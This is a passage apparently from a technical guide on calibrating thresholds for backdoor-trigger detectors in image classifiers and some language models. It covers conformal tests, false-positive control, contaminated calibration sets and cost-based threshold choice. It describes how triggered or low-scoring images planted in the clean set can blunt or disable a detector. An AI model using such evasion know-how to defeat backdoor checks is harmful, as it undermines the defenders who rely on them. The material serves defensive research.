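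The MAD rule does worse because the factor 1.4826 is wrong for a Laplace distribution. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) warns that this factor can cause many false positives when the data are not Gaussian. The right factor is 1 divided by the 75th percentile of the assumed distribution, once that distribution is scaled to have a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a Laplace distribution the factor is 2.04, which lowers the MAD rule's false rejection rate to 1.3%, the same as the Gaussian rule's. To reach 0.5%, the defender must also replace the Gaussian multiplier 2.576 with 3.26.

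For other distributions, a threshold 2.576 standard deviations above the mean can reject up to 13.1% of clean images, by Cantelli's inequality. To guarantee that it rejects at most 0.5% of them for every distribution, the threshold would have to be 14.1 standard deviations above the mean, where it would probably miss most triggers.

*SpecGuard* (2026), which detects backdoors in language models, reports that its false positives come mainly from a long tail of unusual scores on clean queries, mostly ones with short answers.

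*DetectViT* (2026) detects triggers in vision transformers and sets its threshold with a three-standard-deviation rule. For one attack, 77.7% of the clean scores lay within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68.3% for a normal distribution. The shares within two and three standard deviations were close to those of a normal distribution, so the mismatch near the mean did not affect the threshold.

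A sharp peak is a reason to check the tail. A Laplace distribution has 75.7% of scores within one standard deviation of the mean but 1.4% beyond three, compared with 0.27% beyond three for a normal distribution. Among 500 clean images, that is about seven scores instead of one or two. A single test of overall shape can miss this difference, so counting the extreme scores directly is better.

A defender should also choose the null distribution for its fit to clean scores. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest-winning check for backdoored models that, like MM-BD, sets aside the highest class score and fits a distribution to the rest. The contestants tried every distribution in a standard software library and kept the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones. They flagged a model when its p-value was below 0.08. This can work well in a contest that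 supplies both kinds of model, but 0.08 is then only a tuned cut-off, and there is no reason to expect it to flag 8% of clean models. A defender without triggered images can't choose a null distribution this way.

### The conformal guarantee

The conformal rule avoids any assumption about the shape of the scores. Its guarantee follows from a short argument.

1. Suppose the incoming image is clean and comes from the same source as the n clean images. Add its score to theirs, which gives n + 1 scores.
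2. The new image has no special position among them, so each of the n + 1 possible ranks is equally likely if there are no ties.
3. The p-value is the new image's rank, counted from the top, divided by n + 1.
4. The probability that the p-value is at most α is therefore at most α.

Step 2 requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the images would not change the probability of any set of scores. Images drawn independently from one source meet this requirement, but clean photographs from a daytime camera and incoming photographs from a night camera do not. The detector can be of any complexity, as long as the defender fixed it before scoring these images.

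A 0.5% test needs at least 199 clean images to set the threshold alone. With 199, a new clean image has a 1 in 200 chance of scoring higher than all of them, and an image that does so gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/200 = 0.5%. With fewer images, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.5%, so the test never flags anything.

The empirical quantile gives a threshold even when there are too few clean images to achieve the intended false positive rate. If a defender wants a rate of 0.5% and has 100 clean images, the threshold is the highest clean score. A new clean image exceeds that score with probability 1/101, so the average rate is about 1%. With 500 images, the average is 3/501, or about 0.6%.

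Tied scores can make a conformal test useless. When Kou and colleagues applied SCALE-UP with a conformal threshold at a 1% target, it flagged no images because its scores tied at the threshold. Adding a little random noise to break the ties restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the detector then flags a random subset of the images with the highest score. If 8% of clean images have that score, a 1% test would catch only about one in eight triggered images, even if every triggered image had the highest score.

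The guarantee also limits only false rejections. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, limit misses instead by reversing the null hypothesis. They filter poisoned image-caption pairs out of training data, and they assume that a pair is poisoned unless its score is evidence otherwise. If they accept a pair as clean only when p ≤ α, they miss at most a fraction α of poisoned pairs.

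This requires a reference set of poisoned pairs, taken from the pairs whose images and captions match worst. The tested pairs are the ambiguous ones left over, so the two groups may not be exchangeable. A test-time defender who has never seen the trigger has no comparable reference set.

### What one clean set guarantees

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the clean sets a defender might have collected, but a defender has only one. If its scores are unusually low, the threshold will be too low for every later image. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the false rejection rate varies between clean sets. If the scores have no ties, the rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution with mean l/(n + 1), where l is (n + 1)·α rounded down.

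With 500 clean images and α = 0.5%, (n + 1)·α is 2.505, so l = 2. The detector flags an image if its score exceeds the second-highest clean score. Across clean sets, the false rejection rate follows Beta(2, 499), with a mean of 0.40% and a standard deviation of 0.28%. It exceeds 0.5% for 29% of clean sets and 1% for 4% of them.

| Clean images for the threshold | Average false rejection rate (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
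|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.5% |
| 399 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 9.1% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| 999 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.9% |
| 1,999 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.5% |

The average is lower for 500 images because of rounding. The test reaches exactly 0.5% only when n + 1 is a multiple of 200.

A defender who wants a stronger guarantee than a bound on the average false rejection rate can raise the threshold. If the detector flags only images that score higher than all n clean images used to set the threshold, the probability that its false rejection rate exceeds 0.5% is 0.995ⁿ. This probability falls below 10% at n = 460 and below 5% at n = 598.

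Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for at least a chosen share of clean sets, they are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 clean images and a share of 90%, their simplest adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%. By the same formula, a test at the 0.5% level needs about 920 clean images, twice as many as a single threshold fixed in advance needs.

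A Gaussian model, if correct, needs less data than a conformal test. With 500 clean images, the estimated threshold is typically off by 0.09 standard deviations, which puts the false rejection rate between 0.38% and 0.65%. Even with 50 images, too few for a conformal test at this level, the range is about 0.2% to 1.1%. The risk is that the model's tail doesn't match the data, which would make the threshold wrong. With a few hundred images or more, it makes sense to calculate both the Gaussian and conformal thresholds and treat a large difference as a sign that the Gaussian model doesn't fit.

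Kou and colleagues ran the closest practical test of a conformal threshold for backdoor triggers. They planted five kinds of visual trigger and divided their clean steps (one screenshot and one action each) into four parts. They used about 38% to fit the detector, 20% for a preliminary filter and a model of clean behaviour, 19% to set the final threshold and 23% for testing. No app appeared in more than one part, and they repeated the division 20 times.

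At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps, depending on the backdoored agent. In the worst single division, it flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. Some of that excess is due to chance in the small test set, but it is also consistent with the theory, which guarantees the rate only on average, so individual divisions can exceed the target.

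Lowering the target to 0.5% left only one or two clean scores to determine the threshold. The detection rate fell from 96% to 70% for a trigger that can appear anywhere on the screen, and from 90% to 57% for a faint pattern blended over the whole screen. Kou and colleagues therefore claim good detection only at 1%.

With 400 clean images split between the filter and the threshold, detection of the blended pattern was 88%, and with 200 it was 72%. With 100, only 50 were left for the threshold, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 2%, and a 1% test was impossible.

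### One threshold or one for each class

A single threshold can have the right false rejection rate overall even if the rate varies widely between classes. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and clean photographs of ships produce unusually varied scores. The detector might reject 4.1% of clean ship images and 0.1% of clean images from every other class. The overall rate is 0.5%, but someone who mainly photographs ships would see a rate several times higher.

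Kou and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors. Their filter passes about 95% of clean steps without further checks. All the false alarms came from the unusual 5% that remained, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those.

Setting a separate threshold for each class evens out the false-positive rates between classes. The defender has to group the clean images by predicted class, because the true class of an incoming image is unknown. Grouping them this way also means they need no labels. Xiang and colleagues suggest using predicted classes in place of labels for their model-level detector too when the clean set is unlabelled, provided the classifier is accurate.

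Running a separate conformal test for each predicted class requires a much larger clean set. A false-positive rate of 0.5% needs 199 images per class, or 1,990 for CIFAR-10, 8,557 for GTSRB and 39,800 for TinyImageNet. MMDF's tests used 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, which allows a false-positive rate no lower than 2% for each class. They used five per class on the other datasets, which allows no lower than 17%. PRISM avoids this limit by assuming a shape for the distribution of each class's scores and adjusting it for skewness.

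A useful compromise is to standardise the scores within each class and then pool them:

S′ = (S − m_c) / s_c,

where m_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation for predicted class c, estimated from the first part of the clean images. The second part then supplies a single conformal threshold for S′. This removes differences in level and spread between classes, and the overall guarantee remains valid. Classes with longer tails still get more false rejections. With only a few images per class, s_c is itself unreliable, and using it can make the differences worse.

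If an earlier check has identified a single target class, the defender can use most of the clean images to set the threshold for that class.

### Several tests on each image

Each additional test gives a clean image another chance to be flagged. If two tests each have a false rejection rate of 0.5% and the defender flags an image when either test does, the combined rate is between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how often both tests flag the same clean image. A detector that applies a separate 0.5% test in each of 18 network layers could flag up to 9% of clean images.

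The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests and works however the tests are related. To keep the combined false-positive rate of two tests at or below 0.5%, each must run at 0.25%, which raises the minimum number of clean images from 199 to 399. For 18 tests, the minimum is 3,599.

The same problem affects methods that flag any statistic more than a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. *UMD* (2023), which presents a model-level detector that examines pairs of classes, warns that a constant threshold easily causes false detections when there are many statistics. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs. If the pairs' statistics were independent and followed a bell curve, at least one would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean in 11% of clean classifiers. A cut-off of 3.25 standard deviations would reduce this to 5%. *UMD*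 calculates such a cut-off from the bell curve instead of using a fixed one.

Combining the tests into one score usually wastes less data. The defender might standardise each score, take the largest, and set the threshold for that maximum using clean images not used for the standardisation. The threshold then accounts for any relationship between the tests, and 199 images are again enough.

Kou and colleagues combine their filter and main test into a single score. A step that the filter classifies as ordinary gets a score of minus infinity, and any other step gets its score from the main test. They set one conformal threshold for this combined score. Without the filter, detection of the trigger that can appear anywhere fell from 96% to 88%, because the threshold had to be high enough for every kind of clean step.

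A defender may also want to combine evidence from many images, for example to check whether anyone used a trigger today. Conformal p-values computed from the same clean set are not independent, because if that set's scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many incoming images as clean ones, a nominal 5% Fisher test gives a false alarm about 20.5% of the time.

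The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also provably remains valid. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean images among those flagged. Given a chosen limit q on this rate, the procedure sorts the p-values of N incoming images from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·q/N, and flags the first i images.

With 10,000 images and q = 10%, a single triggered image needs a p-value of 0.00001, which requires 99,999 clean images. If 100 of the images are triggered, a p-value of 0.001 is enough for all of them, which requires only 999 clean images. The procedure is therefore better at detecting repeated use of a trigger than a single use.

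### When the incoming images change

A threshold applies to the conditions in which the defender collected the clean images. A new camera, dimmer light or stronger compression can shift the scores of all clean images even when there is no attack.

Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold rejects 0.5% of clean images, as intended. If new lighting raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the detector rejects 1.9% of clean images. If the average stays the same but the spread grows by a fifth, it rejects 1.6%. If the average falls by half a standard deviation, it rejects only 0.1%, but it also misses more triggered images if their scores fall too.

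A change in the mix of classes has a similar effect even when the scores within each class stay the same. In the earlier example, if the owner moves the camera to a harbour and ships become 60% of the images, the false rejection rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class largely prevents this, as long as the classifier's mistakes don't change much.

A small change in how a network is trained can make a threshold unreliable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a check of language models that sets its threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. Two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the check still detected every backdoored model in that run.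 This suggests dividing an image detector's scores by a measure of scale, such as the network's usual margin size, before reusing a threshold on another network, though recalibrating on the new network is safer.

Some detectors tolerate moderate changes. Kou and colleagues applied six harmless changes to the inputs of two backdoored agents, and the false rejection rate stayed between 0.5% and 0.9%. But the filter didn't flag more steps as unusual after these changes, so the test doesn't cover changes that affect the network as strongly as a trigger does.

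Tracking the whole distribution of p-values reveals a change sooner than tracking the share of flagged images, since 500 images produce only two or three alarms at a rate of 0.5%. The p-values of clean images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 10% should be below 0.1. In the lighting example, this share rises to 22%, which is obvious after a few hundred images.

The pattern of p-values can also help distinguish an attack from a change in conditions. If 1% of incoming images carry a trigger that gives them very high scores, the share of p-values below 0.1 rises only from 10% to 10.9%, while the share of flagged images triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. A change in lighting, by contrast, moves ordinary scores as well as extreme ones. This is only a guide, since a new kind of clean image can also produce a few extreme scores.

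When conditions change, the best solution is to collect new clean images under the new conditions. If only the class mix has changed, the defender can keep the old images and weight each clean score by the new share of its class divided by the old share. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) cites versions of the conformal method that use such weights. These weights can't correct for new lighting that alters the scores within a class.

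### Triggered images in the clean set

If the defender replaces old clean images with recent ones from live traffic, some of the new images may carry the trigger. Their high scores raise the threshold, so the detector misses later images with the same trigger.

A few triggered images in the calibration set can sharply lower the detection rate. Suppose five of the defender's 500 supposedly clean images carry a trigger, and the detector scores every triggered image higher than every clean one. At α = 0.5%, the conformal threshold is the second-highest of the 500 scores, which belongs to a triggered image. A new triggered image exceeds it only if it ranks first or second among the six triggered images, so the detection rate falls from 100% to 33%.

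A threshold set from a fitted curve moves less in this situation. If clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the five triggered images all score 6, the Gaussian threshold rises from 2.58 to 3.05. The threshold based on the median and MAD rises only to 2.62. Later images that score 6 still exceed both thresholds. The conformal rule handles an unknown tail better, but it depends on the few highest scores, which an attacker can most easily corrupt.

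Bashari and colleagues studied contamination using CIFAR-10 photographs as normal images and pictures from six other datasets as outliers. The outliers did not contain backdoor triggers, but the effect on a threshold should be similar. The table shows average false rejection rates at a target of 1%.

| Outliers in the reference set | Keep every image | Drop the highest scores | Remove only confirmed outliers |
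|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Outliers in the reference set made the test too cautious. When they made up 5% of the set, the test missed many outliers, and it would have detected almost twice as many with a perfectly clean set. Dropping the highest-scoring images without checking them overcorrected, because it also removed normal images.

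The last column shows the results when a person examined the 50 images with the highest scores and removed only real outliers. This raised the detection rate by 17%, 52% and 79% at the three levels of contamination, compared with keeping every image. Checking 50 random images and keeping only the clean ones took the same effort but detected nothing at a 1% target, because even if all 50 are clean, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

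The caution in the table depends on the outliers having high scores. Bashari and colleagues point out that contamination can raise the false rejection rate if the outliers score lower than normal images. An attacker could therefore try to make a detector unusable by adding many low-scoring images to the clean set, which would lower the threshold and cause false alarms.

Dropping high scores can be reasonable if they are known to be too high. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) calibrate a model-level detector on a small number of clean networks, which they train with the same architecture as the suspect classifier but much less data. These networks tend to score higher than a properly trained clean classifier, so the method optionally ignores the highest scores, up to a fifth of the total. This weakens the guarantee. With 100 calibration networks and a 5% test, ignoring the top 20 raises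 the mean of their bound on the false alarm rate from 6% to 25%. The actual rate can be much lower if the calibration scores really are too high.

A defender who fits a curve can leave out suspicious scores without this bias by fitting a truncated curve, as Xiang and colleagues did in their 2019 detector. They excluded the highest scores, which might have come from a backdoor, and fitted the distribution of the others on the condition that they lie below the cut-off. The fitted parameters determine the full curve, including the part above the cut-off. An ordinary fit to the same scores would set the threshold too low, as happens in MM-BD. The truncated fit still depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

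Checking high-scoring images by eye works only if people can recognise a trigger, and people often mistook the warped images in *WaNet* for genuine photographs. The defender should therefore use clean images that the attacker could not have influenced, such as photographs taken by the defender's own staff, and should not add images from live traffic just because the detector accepted them.

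## Choosing between false rejections and missed triggers

A defender can use clean images to set a threshold for any chosen false rejection rate, but can't choose the best rate from clean images alone. That choice depends on how often triggered images arrive and how much harm each kind of error does.

The example below uses a hypothetical detector whose scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean images and 3 for triggered ones. The detector flags an image when the image's score exceeds a threshold t. The false rejection rate is then 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − 3), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

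| Threshold | False rejection rate (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.5 | 34 |
| 2.33 | 1 | 25 |
| 1.64 | 5 | 9 |

### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false rejection rate for every threshold. In the example, the detection rate is 66% at a false rejection rate of 0.5%, 75% at 1% and 91% at 5%. Every ROC curve ends where the detector flags all images and so catches all triggers. Xiang and colleagues point out in *CBD* that a guarantee of detection is therefore worthless without a limit on false positives.

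AUROC, the ranking probability that most papers report, is the area under this curve. It equals the average detection rate over all false rejection rates from 0 to 100%, and is 0.983 in the example. Rates below 1% are only a hundredth of that range, so a detector that missed every trigger at those rates would lower its AUROC by at most 0.01.

Suppose a second detector scores 1.7% of clean images above every triggered image and the rest below every triggered image. Its AUROC is also 0.983. At a false rejection rate of 0.5% or 1%, its threshold lies among the high-scoring clean images and it misses every trigger, while at 5% it misses none. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), on attacks against a surgical robot, warns that a few clean readings with very high scores can determine the threshold even when the AUROC remains high.

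*A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019) gives a similar example from network security. If all the attacks rank between 900th and 1,000th among 200,000 items, the AUROC is above 0.995, but an analyst has to read about 900 harmless items before reaching the first attack. The problem is milder for backdoor detectors. *SpecGuard*, the detector for language models, has an AUROC between 0.929 and 0.974, depending on the attack. To catch 95% of triggered queries, it has to wrongly flag 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones.

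Relative gains in AUROC are harder still to interpret. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian et al., 2023) reports improvements of up to 300% over an earlier defence. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the earlier defence must have scored well below 0.5, the level of random guessing, in that case.

A partial area leaves out the irrelevant part of the curve. If D(r) is the detection rate at false rejection rate r, the partial area up to α, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, is

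(1/α) · ∫ D(r) dr, with r running from 0 to α.

Over false rejection rates up to 1%, the bell-curve detector scores 0.63 and the second detector scores 0. Extending the range to 5% raises the scores to 0.81 and 0.66, which again hides most of the second detector's failure. The range should therefore stop at the highest rate the owner would accept. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* cautions that comparisons of partial areas depend strongly on the chosen range and may lack statistical power. The ROC curves of Wang and colleagues for MMDF illustrate the lack of power, because they use 1,000 clean images per attack and only five of those determine the part below 0.5%.

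The detection rate at one stated false rejection rate is easier to interpret than either area. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a paper on attacks that guess whether a record was in a training set, recommends reporting it alongside a ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis. One attack in that paper detects nothing at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) cites experts who put the tolerable false positive rate for antivirus software at about 1 in 10,000 or less. At that rate, the bell-curve detector misses 76% of triggers.

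### How rare triggers affect the meaning of a flag

Suppose a million images arrive and 100 of them carry the trigger. The share of triggered images, here 1 in 10,000, is the base rate.

| False rejection rate (%) | Clean images flagged | Triggered images flagged | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 66 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 75 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 91 | 0.2 |

With a base rate π, a detection rate D and a false rejection rate α, the share of correct flags is

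π·D / (π·D + (1 − π)·α).

Catching more triggers hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 triggers at a false rejection rate of 0.5%, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the threshold would have to rise to about 4.25, where the detector catches 11 of the 100 triggers. Setting that threshold without assuming how the scores of clean images are distributed would take over 90,000 clean images.

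People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considers a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector catches all 20, it needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects the security officer to start ignoring the alarms. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers discuss false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can judge the workload. The surgical robot's monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false positive rate of 0.5% would mean 79 false alarms an hour.

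When a classifier has no backdoor, the base rate is zero, so every flag is false. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines two detectors of poisoned training images, covers this case with control runs on clean data. Without poisoned images, the detection rate and AUROC are undefined, but the false positive rate can still be measured. Some of the CIFAR-10 controls produced false positives, which the paper does not explain.

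### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that a missed trigger costs 1,000 times as much as a false rejection, which costs one unit. For the million images, the totals are:

| False rejection rate (%) | Cost of false rejections | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 33,600 | 38,600 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 8,800 | 58,800 |

The 1% setting is the cheapest of the three. Without a detector, the 100 triggers would cost 100,000 units.

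A general rule gives the best threshold. Let f₀(s) and f₁(s) be the heights of the clean and triggered curves at score s, and let C_F and C_M be the losses from a false rejection and a missed trigger.

1. Among images with scores near s, the clean ones are present in proportion to (1 − π)·f₀(s) and the triggered ones in proportion to π·f₁(s).
2. Flagging all of these images costs C_F·(1 − π)·f₀(s), because the clean ones become false rejections.
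3. Accepting them all costs C_M·π·f₁(s), because the triggered ones become misses.
4. Flagging is cheaper when the cost in line 2 is below the cost in line 3, which means

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > [(1 − π) / π] · (C_F / C_M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score is among triggered images than among clean ones. The right side depends only on the base rate and the costs, and in the example it is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. For these two bell curves, the likelihood ratio is exp(3s − 4.5), which exceeds 10 when s is above 2.27. At a threshold of 2.27, the false rejection rate is 1.2%, the miss rate is 23% and the total cost is 34,900, almost the same as at a false rejection rate of 1%.

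The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, so the best threshold is where the slope is 10. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that rejects inputs with a likelihood ratio above a cut-off misses as few triggers as any test based on the same score can at the same false rejection rate. A single cut-off on the score itself achieves this only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. If triggered scores were more spread out than clean ones, unusually low scores could also be evidence of a trigger.

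| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio cut-off | Best false rejection rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | Total cost | Cost without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.12 | 51 | 6,300 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.2 | 23 | 34,900 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 133,600 | 1,000,000 |

A badly chosen threshold can be worse than no threshold. If each miss causes a loss of only 100 units, the 1% setting leads to a total loss of 12,500, compared with 10,000 for accepting every image. Misjudging the loss per miss by a factor of two matters much less. An owner who assumes 1,000 when the true figure is 500 or 2,000 incurs a total loss only 7% or 8% higher than necessary.

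*Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* criticises two popular ways of choosing a threshold for ignoring prevalence and cost. One picks the point on the ROC curve nearest the corner of perfect detection. The other maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. In the example, the Youden index gives a false rejection rate of 6.7% and a cost of 73,500, more than twice the minimum.

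The result of the check before deployment can help estimate the base rate. Suppose, as before, that one in ten downloaded classifiers has a backdoor and that attackers put the trigger on one in 1,000 of the images those classifiers receive, which gives the average of 1 in 10,000. With MM-BD's original error rates, the best false rejection rate becomes 4% if the check raises an alarm and 0.12% if the classifier passes. With the error rates from the later test by Yu and colleagues, the two rates become 1.8% and 1.0%, so the result of the check would make little difference.

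An attacker who learns the owner's estimate can also send more or fewer triggered images than expected. The base rate in the formula is therefore an assumption about the attacker's behaviour, so the calculation is worth repeating with rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

### What to do with a flagged image

How much harm a false rejection does depends on how the owner handles flagged images. If the system refuses to classify them, a flagged image with a trigger does no harm, but a user whose clean image is flagged has to retake the photograph or find another way to get an answer. Refusal suits a photo-sorting service better than a car that must react to a road sign, because the car has to do something, such as slow down, even without an answer.

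Instead of refusing flagged images, the system can send them to a fallback model. If a refusal has a penalty of 1, a wrong answer has a penalty of w, and the fallback's accuracy on flagged clean images is a, then its expected penalty per flagged clean image is (1 − a)·w. With a = 85% and w = 1, this is 0.15. The best false rejection rate in the example then rises to about 5%, and the total penalty falls from 34,900 to about 16,300, not counting any wrong answers on flagged triggered images. With w = 10, the fallback's expected penalty is 1.5 per flagged clean image, so refusal is better.

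Accuracy on flagged images can be far lower than average accuracy. For MMDF, this accuracy is zero on flagged clean images that the original network classified correctly, because the bounded network cannot repeat the original label. Allowing it to repeat the label would fix this, but the bounded network would then return the attacker's class for some chessboard triggers that MMDF now catches.

Checking only the suspected target class reduces the clean accuracy lost to a fallback. With a patch trigger and one target class on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' activation correction flagged 13.9% of clean target-class images. Clean accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.3%, because about one image in ten came from the target class.

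Human review avoids most false rejections but takes time for every flag. At 30 seconds per image, the 0.5% setting requires 42 hours of work to find 66 triggered images. If reviewers can handle only about 1,000 of the million images, the false rejection rate has to be 0.1%, and the detector catches 46 of the 100 triggers. Reviewers who see each image next to its predicted label only need to notice that the label is wrong, such as a frog labelled as an airplane, and don't have to recognise the trigger. This is harder when the classes look alike, or when nearly 99% of the flagged images contain no trigger, as at the 0.5% setting.

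### Combining two detectors

Suppose the defender adds a second detector whose scores follow the same two bell curves and whose errors are independent of the first detector's. Each detector misses 34% of triggers at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

Under an "either" rule, the defender flags an image if at least one detector does. The defender misses a trigger only if both detectors miss it, so the miss rate falls to 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%. The false rejection rate almost doubles, to 1.0%. Under a "both" rule, the defender flags an image only if both detectors do. The false rejection rate falls to 0.0025%, but the miss rate rises to 56%.

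The "both" rule does poorly in these figures, but they don't reflect the much lower threshold it allows each detector. In the following table, each arrangement has a combined false rejection rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | False rejection rate of each detector (%) | Combined miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 25 |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 11 |
| Both flag | 10 | 8 |
| Sum of the two scores | one threshold for the sum | 3 |

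Adding the scores works best here because strong evidence from one detector can make up for weak evidence from the other. The "both" rule takes less computation, since the second detector has to run only on the images that the first one flags. This makes it practical to follow a fast test with a slow one such as TeCo.

The gain shrinks if the detectors make the same mistakes, and a second detector adds nothing if both always give the same result. If the two scores have correlation ρ within the clean images and within the triggered ones, the scaled sum separates the two groups by 6/√(2 + 2ρ) standard deviations. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the miss rate is 3% for ρ = 0, 13% for ρ = 0.5 and 23% for ρ = 0.9.

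The detectors' errors are likely to be correlated when both detectors depend on the same property of the trigger. For instance, a weakly learned trigger may not widen the margin much or survive blending, so both MMDF and STRIP could miss it. A defender can measure the correlation on clean images but needs test attacks to measure it on triggered images.

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) combines two altered copies of the suspect network. Training one copy briefly on wrongly labelled clean images isolates the backdoor, much as the first step of LMR does. Training the other on correctly labelled clean images weakens the backdoor. The method then divides the second copy's confidence in the suspect network's predicted label by the first copy's, and rejects the image if the ratio is low. The logarithm of this ratio is a difference between two scores, so the method resembles the sum in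 the table. Against the warp on CIFAR-10, it caught over 97% of triggered images with a false rejection rate below 1%.

Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, assuming that both copies give accurate probabilities. But the copies only give the probability of a label for a given image, and a full likelihood ratio would also compare how common the image itself is among clean and triggered images. The lemma therefore doesn't show that their score is optimal, though the result on the warp suggests it can work well.

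### Counting flags over time

When only 1.3% of flags are correct, a single flag is weak evidence of a trigger, but an unusually large number of flags can reveal an attack. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 clean images "airplane" each day and the detector flags 0.5% of them, or five on average. If the flags are independent, the daily count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k flags is exp(−5)·5^k / k!. The probability of 15 or more flags in a day is 0.00023. With ten such classes, raising an alarm at 15 flags would therefore cause slightly less than one false alarm a year.

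At a detection rate of 66%, 15 triggered images in one day add ten flags on average, so the count reaches 15 and sets off the alarm slightly more than half the time. With 25 triggered images, this happens about 99% of the time. An attacker who sends one triggered image a day will probably never set off the alarm.

Counting flags separately for each predicted class helps when the attack has one target. If the owner pooled all ten classes, 50 flags would be normal, and an equally rare count would be about 77. The attack could then cause about 27 extra flags, instead of ten, before the owner noticed it. An all-to-all attack spreads the extra flags over the classes, so a pooled count is better in that case.

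The Poisson calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If calibration error makes the true false rejection rate 1% instead of 0.5%, the average window has ten flags, and one window in 12 has 15 or more. Flags also tend to arrive in groups, for example when a camera photographs the same unusual airplane repeatedly. If the daily count still averages five but has a variance of 10 instead of 5, a negative binomial distribution gives 15 or more flags in about one window in 100. Counts from past periods that the owner trusts are therefore a better basis for the alarm than the nominal rate.

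*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves a limit on what any form of pooling can achieve. Suppose each of N images independently carries a trigger with probability γ during an attack. Then the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate for the whole window is at least

½ − ½·γ·N·TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if clean and triggered images have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For the two bell curves TV is 0.87. If an attack adds only 0.1 triggered images to a window on average, the average error is at least 46%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. The limit applies even to a detector that knows both distributions exactly.

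An alarm based on counts also comes late, after the attacker has sent several triggered images and the detector has probably missed some. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. The owner of an image classifier could reject individual flagged images immediately and reserve stronger measures, such as human review of every "airplane" label, for days when the count is unusually high. The estimated base rate for that class is higher on those days, so the cost rule also supports a lower threshold.

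## Testing a detector before relying on it

The best threshold, the benefit of a second detector and the power of a daily count all depend on the miss rate, which can't be measured on clean images. Estimating it requires training backdoored networks, giving them triggered images and counting how many the detector misses. Small choices in this test can make a weak detector look strong.

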